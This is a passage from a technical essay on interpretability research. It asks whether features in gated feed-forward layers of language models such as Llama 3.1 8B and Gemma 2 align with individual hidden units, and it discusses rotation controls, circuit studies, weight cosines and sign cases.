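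The increase in loss after retraining is therefore weak evidence about the original model's basis. A bilinear model with nearly the same loss may have different hidden units, and the function it computes may determine those units even without Swish. The ReLU swap is more relevant because it shows that the non-bilinear part, through which the gate helps distinguish hidden units, matters greatly on ordinary text.

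Still, the swap changes the gate function and leaves the hidden units alone. One could test the units more directly by keeping Swish and exchanging the gate row and value row of every unit. If a unit's gate input is a and its value is b, this changes its activation by

ab(sigmoid(b) − sigmoid(a)),

and leaves the bilinear part of each layer's function the same, so any rise in loss would come from the non-bilinear part. To test the hidden axes themselves, one would rotate pairs of units whose down columns are nearly parallel, since this is where a bilinear layer comes closest to allowing free rotation.

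## Do trained models align their features with the hidden units?

A layer's function can determine its hidden units exactly without any unit representing a single feature. Suppose feature A raises the activations of two units by 1 each, while feature B raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The first unit responds equally to both features, so we can't tell from its activation alone which one is present. If the two units' columns of the down projection are a + b and a − b, feature A adds 2a to the output and feature B adds 2b. The layer represents the two features separately, along the diagonals of its hidden space instead of the axes.

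A layer may also have more features than units. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units per layer, and the sparse autoencoders in one published set for this model each have 32,768 features. Researchers choose the size of an autoencoder, so it doesn't measure how many features the model represents. But if a layer used that many features, more than half of them could not have their own unit. According to Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the resulting superposition also makes a neuron's contribution to its features depend on context.

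### What to compare the hidden units with

A few interpretable units are weak evidence of alignment, because other directions in the hidden space might be just as interpretable. The natural control is to record the hidden vector h for many tokens, multiply these vectors by a random rotation R, and compare how interpretable the coordinates of h and Rh are. Only the recorded vectors are rotated, so the model's predictions stay the same. Godfrey and colleagues used this control in image models.

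Each hidden activation in a gated layer is a product, so an idealised bilinear unit with random weights has a kurtosis of 9. Each coordinate of the rotated vector Rh is a weighted sum of thousands of activations, so if these are roughly independent, its kurtosis is close to the normal distribution's value of 3. Even an untrained layer would therefore look sparser along its hidden axes than along rotated ones. This difference in sparsity would show that training aligned the features only if it were larger in the trained model than in an untrained one.

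Learned dictionaries, such as sparse autoencoders, are a harder standard than random rotations because training optimises their directions for sparse descriptions. Hidden units that do better than random rotations but worse than a good dictionary would be partly aligned with the model's features.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared the down columns of an ungated GELU model with random directions, measuring how closely each points towards the output vector of any single token. For a random direction, the highest cosine with any token's output vector is 0.143. The median column exceeded this by only 0.006 in the last third of the layers and not at all in earlier layers. So a typical unit in this model doesn't write towards one particular token, though it could still write a concept that no single token expresses.

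### Circuits made of single units

The most direct evidence for alignment in gated models comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Transluce, an AI research organisation, and Stanford University. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they looked for circuits, which are small sets of components that account for a particular behaviour. Their main test was subject-verb agreement. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

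The team scored each component by its estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest-scoring components, and fixed the others at their average values. A good circuit preserves the preference when all other components are fixed this way, and fixing the circuit itself removes the preference.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 hidden units met both conditions almost perfectly. The model has 458,752 hidden units across its 32 layers. Arora and colleagues also built circuits from other components:

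- **Coordinates of the feed-forward layers' outputs.** These circuits had to be about 100 times as large to work equally well.
- **Sparse autoencoder features.** With a standard scoring method, these circuits were somewhat smaller than those made of hidden units. With a better method, hidden units matched the autoencoders trained on feed-forward outputs.

Results for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which have GeGLU layers, were similar.

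The comparison with autoencoders is the more informative of the two because autoencoders are trained to find sparse features, yet they did little better than the model's own hidden units. That may be partly because they reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the result comes from a single grammatical task.

Comparing hidden units with layer outputs doesn't test the effect of rotating the hidden axes, because the output vector has 4,096 coordinates instead of 14,336 and belongs to the residual stream, where the architecture favours no axes. Arora and colleagues suggest that hidden units do better because the element-wise nonlinearity gives them a privileged basis, but their experiment can't separate this explanation from the effect of the product.

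A rotation control would be easy to add. A unit's score is the change in its activation between two prompts times the gradient of the preference with respect to that activation. Applying the same rotation to the vector of changes and the vector of gradients preserves the sum of the scores but distributes it differently across coordinates. If one unit in a layer accounted for the whole effect, each rotated coordinate would account for 1/14,336 of it on average.

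Arora and colleagues also studied how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 units with high scores, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of the 50 such questions they tested, changing a single unit in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

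These results show that some units have a clear role, but the team selected units for their influence and, in part, for their meaning, so a typical unit may be much less clear. *do we need sparsity afterall*, a short informal project on Gemma 2 2B, describes most of the model's units as dense and polysemantic. The small set of units with the most influence on the next token tended to have sharper activation peaks.

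### What the weights show

Weight vectors provide evidence about every unit, not only those that researchers have singled out as interesting. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* measures the cosines between each unit's gate row, value row and down column in 12 gated models to compare the directions the unit reads with the direction it writes.

In Llama 3.2 3B, 25 percent of the units have a down column whose cosine with the gate or value row is above 0.5 in absolute value, and in layers 7 to 11 up to half do. Random vectors of this dimension have cosines of about 0.02, so chance can't explain this. In more than 80 percent of these units, the down column points in roughly the same direction as the value row but not the gate row. When the gate is open, such a unit strengthens the direction that its value row reads. These units dominate the early-middle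 layers of all 12 models. In the last layers, the down column tends to oppose the value row.

Not all of this is evidence for the hidden axes. The average of u_i·d_i over a layer's m units is the trace of W_uW_o divided by m. Rotating the value rows and down columns together replaces W_u with QW_u and W_o with W_oQᵀ, which leaves the trace unchanged. So if a layer's down columns resemble its value rows on average, they would still do so after any rotation of the hidden axes.

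The differences between units are better evidence. Suppose all the vectors have length 1, and half the units have a cosine of 0.6 while the other half have 0. After a random rotation, nearly every unit would have a cosine of about 0.3, provided the vectors are otherwise unrelated. In the last few layers of Llama 3.2 3B, a group of units whose outputs oppose what they read is visibly separate from the main cluster, and almost every layer has many outliers. A random rotation would probably merge these groups, so training seems to give individual units distinct roles.

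Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, provide similar evidence from the output side. They calculated how much each down column raises or lowers the score of every token in the vocabulary, and took the kurtosis of these effects. A high kurtosis means that the column strongly affects a few tokens and has little effect on the rest. In OLMo 2 7B, a SwiGLU model, the effects were almost normally distributed before training. The median kurtosis rose sharply early in training, especially in the middle and final layers.

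Rotated hidden axes would probably not show this pattern. Adding k columns of equal length whose effects on the vocabulary are independent reduces the excess kurtosis to 1/k of its original value, and a random rotation combines thousands of columns. Tokens with unusually long output vectors could still raise the kurtosis along every axis, so measuring the rotated columns directly would be a useful check.

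A unit can be interpretable even if neither of its rows points straight at its concept. Most units in the 12 models have nearly perpendicular gate and value rows, yet in several case studies both rows appear to detect the same thing. For example, a unit in OLMo 7B promotes "well" when both rows detect that "well" is a likely next word. Perpendicular rows can both partly align with the same direction, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do with (1, 1), each with a cosine of 0.71. The unit's activation is large and positive only if both rows detect the concept, which makes the unit more selective than either row alone. The case studies cover a few units chosen because they seemed likely to be interpretable, so they don't show how common this is.

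### Several concepts in one unit

Avrahamy and colleagues also found that single units often combine several concepts. Their method, ROTATE, takes one of a unit's weight vectors, either its gate row or its down column, and rotates it within the residual stream space to find a nearby direction that strongly affects only a few tokens. It then excludes those tokens and searches again, 50 times in all. The rotation changes neither the hidden unit nor the hidden axes.

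They tested the method on 100 random units in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B and two of Gemma 2 2B. A language model described each direction found in a gate row, then wrote texts that did and didn't match the description. The matching texts activated the unit more strongly for 46 to 71 percent of the directions, depending on the layer, compared with 33 to 49 percent for directions from sparse autoencoders and 17 to 25 percent for a random baseline.

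In another test, a language model was given a text that strongly activated a unit and picked the matching description from five options. It was correct 49 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

Down columns also appear to contain separable concepts. When the model put a column's content into words, removing one direction from the column made that direction's tokens 87 to 90 percent less frequent. Removing a different direction made those same tokens slightly more frequent.

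These results don't measure how many concepts a unit has, because ROTATE returns a fixed number of directions and many of them fail the first test. The method also finds only concepts that show up in the vocabulary. But there is strong evidence, from randomly chosen units, that many units respond to more than one thing. The evidence doesn't show whether other hidden axes would be any better, because the concepts that Avrahamy and colleagues found are parts of a unit's weight vectors, not mixtures of units.

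### The signs of the gate and the value

One source of multiple meanings is specific to gated layers. The gate input and the value can each be positive or negative, which gives four cases, and a unit can play a different role in each. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, present a tool that shows text examples for each case separately. They ran OLMo 7B on about 20 million tokens and examined one unit in its last layer whose down column points towards "again":

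| Gate input | Value | Share of tokens | Texts with the strongest activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | part of the remaining 15% | no clear pattern |
| positive | negative | 67.7% | next word is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| negative | positive | part of the remaining 15% | no clear pattern |
| negative | negative | 17.3% | "again" is the next word or a plausible one |

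In the case that matches the down column, where both signs are negative, the activation never exceeds 1.58, while over all cases it ranges from −5.12 to 3.48. A list of the unit's strongest activations would therefore contain no examples about "again".

The sign of the value is arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) described the same unit with the signs of its value row and down column flipped, so the activations that promote "again" were negative in their description.

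A bilinear unit's output can be as strong when both inputs are negative as when both are positive. Swish makes the output much weaker whenever the gate input is negative, but these cases still matter. According to *Closed Gates Leak* (2026), later work by Gerstner and colleagues found that units that oppose what they read have a strong effect when their gate inputs are negative. The paper also notes that units that strengthen what they read rarely have positive gate inputs. When the gate output is negative, such a unit instead weakens the direction it reads.

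A unit's positive and negative activations can also occur on different kinds of text. In Gemma 2 2B, one unit studied by Avrahamy and colleagues has positive activations on code and technical text about negation, and negative activations on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". Some units in the subject-verb circuits are similar. Automatic descriptions link one unit's positive activations to chemical production and its negative activations to words such as the French "pourrait" and "va".

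Alignment looks better if we count the two signs of a unit's activation as separate features. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. *Closed Gates Leak* reports that, in 2026 work by Shabalin and Piotrowski, many of the features that transcoders learned in gated models were single gated units split by the sign of their activation. This is good evidence for alignment because nothing forces a transcoder to reuse the model's units. However, "many" may mean less than half, and the remaining features could be spread over several units.

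### What could cause the alignment

None of this evidence isolates the effect of Swish or GELU. That would require training bilinear and SwiGLU models in the same way and comparing how closely their features align with the hidden units. The matched language models of Pearce and colleagues come close, but the published comparison covers only their losses.

An informal 2026 experiment compared the internal structure of bilinear, SwiGLU and ReLU networks on toy tasks: addition and multiplication modulo 97, and finding the next point on a cycle of 400. Each network had one layer of 64 hidden units, and all used the same training settings. All three learned the tasks. When the learned step was applied repeatedly on the cycle, the bilinear network stayed accurate for about 80 steps, SwiGLU for about 50 and ReLU for fewer than 5. The main results come from one random seed, though other seeds reportedly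 gave similar patterns.

The experiment measured the relation between inputs and outputs, not the hidden units, so any two sets of hidden units that compute the same function would have received the same scores. The results suggest that the gate affects which function a small network learns, but they don't show whether features align with the units.

The element-wise product is another possible cause of alignment. It singles out the hidden axes even without a gate function, so if a sparse set of features makes the task easier to learn, training could align those features with the units whether or not the layer has a gate function. Arora and colleagues speculate that gated layers let models store more features while keeping activations sparse. The product, the gate function or both might produce this effect.

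Adam may also align features with the hidden units, because its updates depend on the axes in which the weights are stored. For example, a bilinear layer can compute x₁² + x₂² with two units. Rotating the pair changes neither the function nor the sum of the squared weights, so plain gradient descent doesn't favor any rotation, even with weight decay, but Adam can. The evidence that Adam does this in language models comes from the residual stream. Caples notes in a post on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic's researchers arrived at this explanation by eliminating others. Whether Adam has the same effect on hidden units is an open question.

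Researchers could separate the effects of the elementwise product, the gate function and the optimizer by training models with bilinear and SwiGLU layers, each with Adam and with an optimizer whose updates rotate along with the hidden axes. For each of the four combinations, they would measure how much sparser or more interpretable the hidden units are than randomly rotated axes, before and after training and with several seeds. If this advantage grew equally in all four, the product would be enough to explain it. If it grew more with SwiGLU under both optimizers, the gate function would explain the difference.
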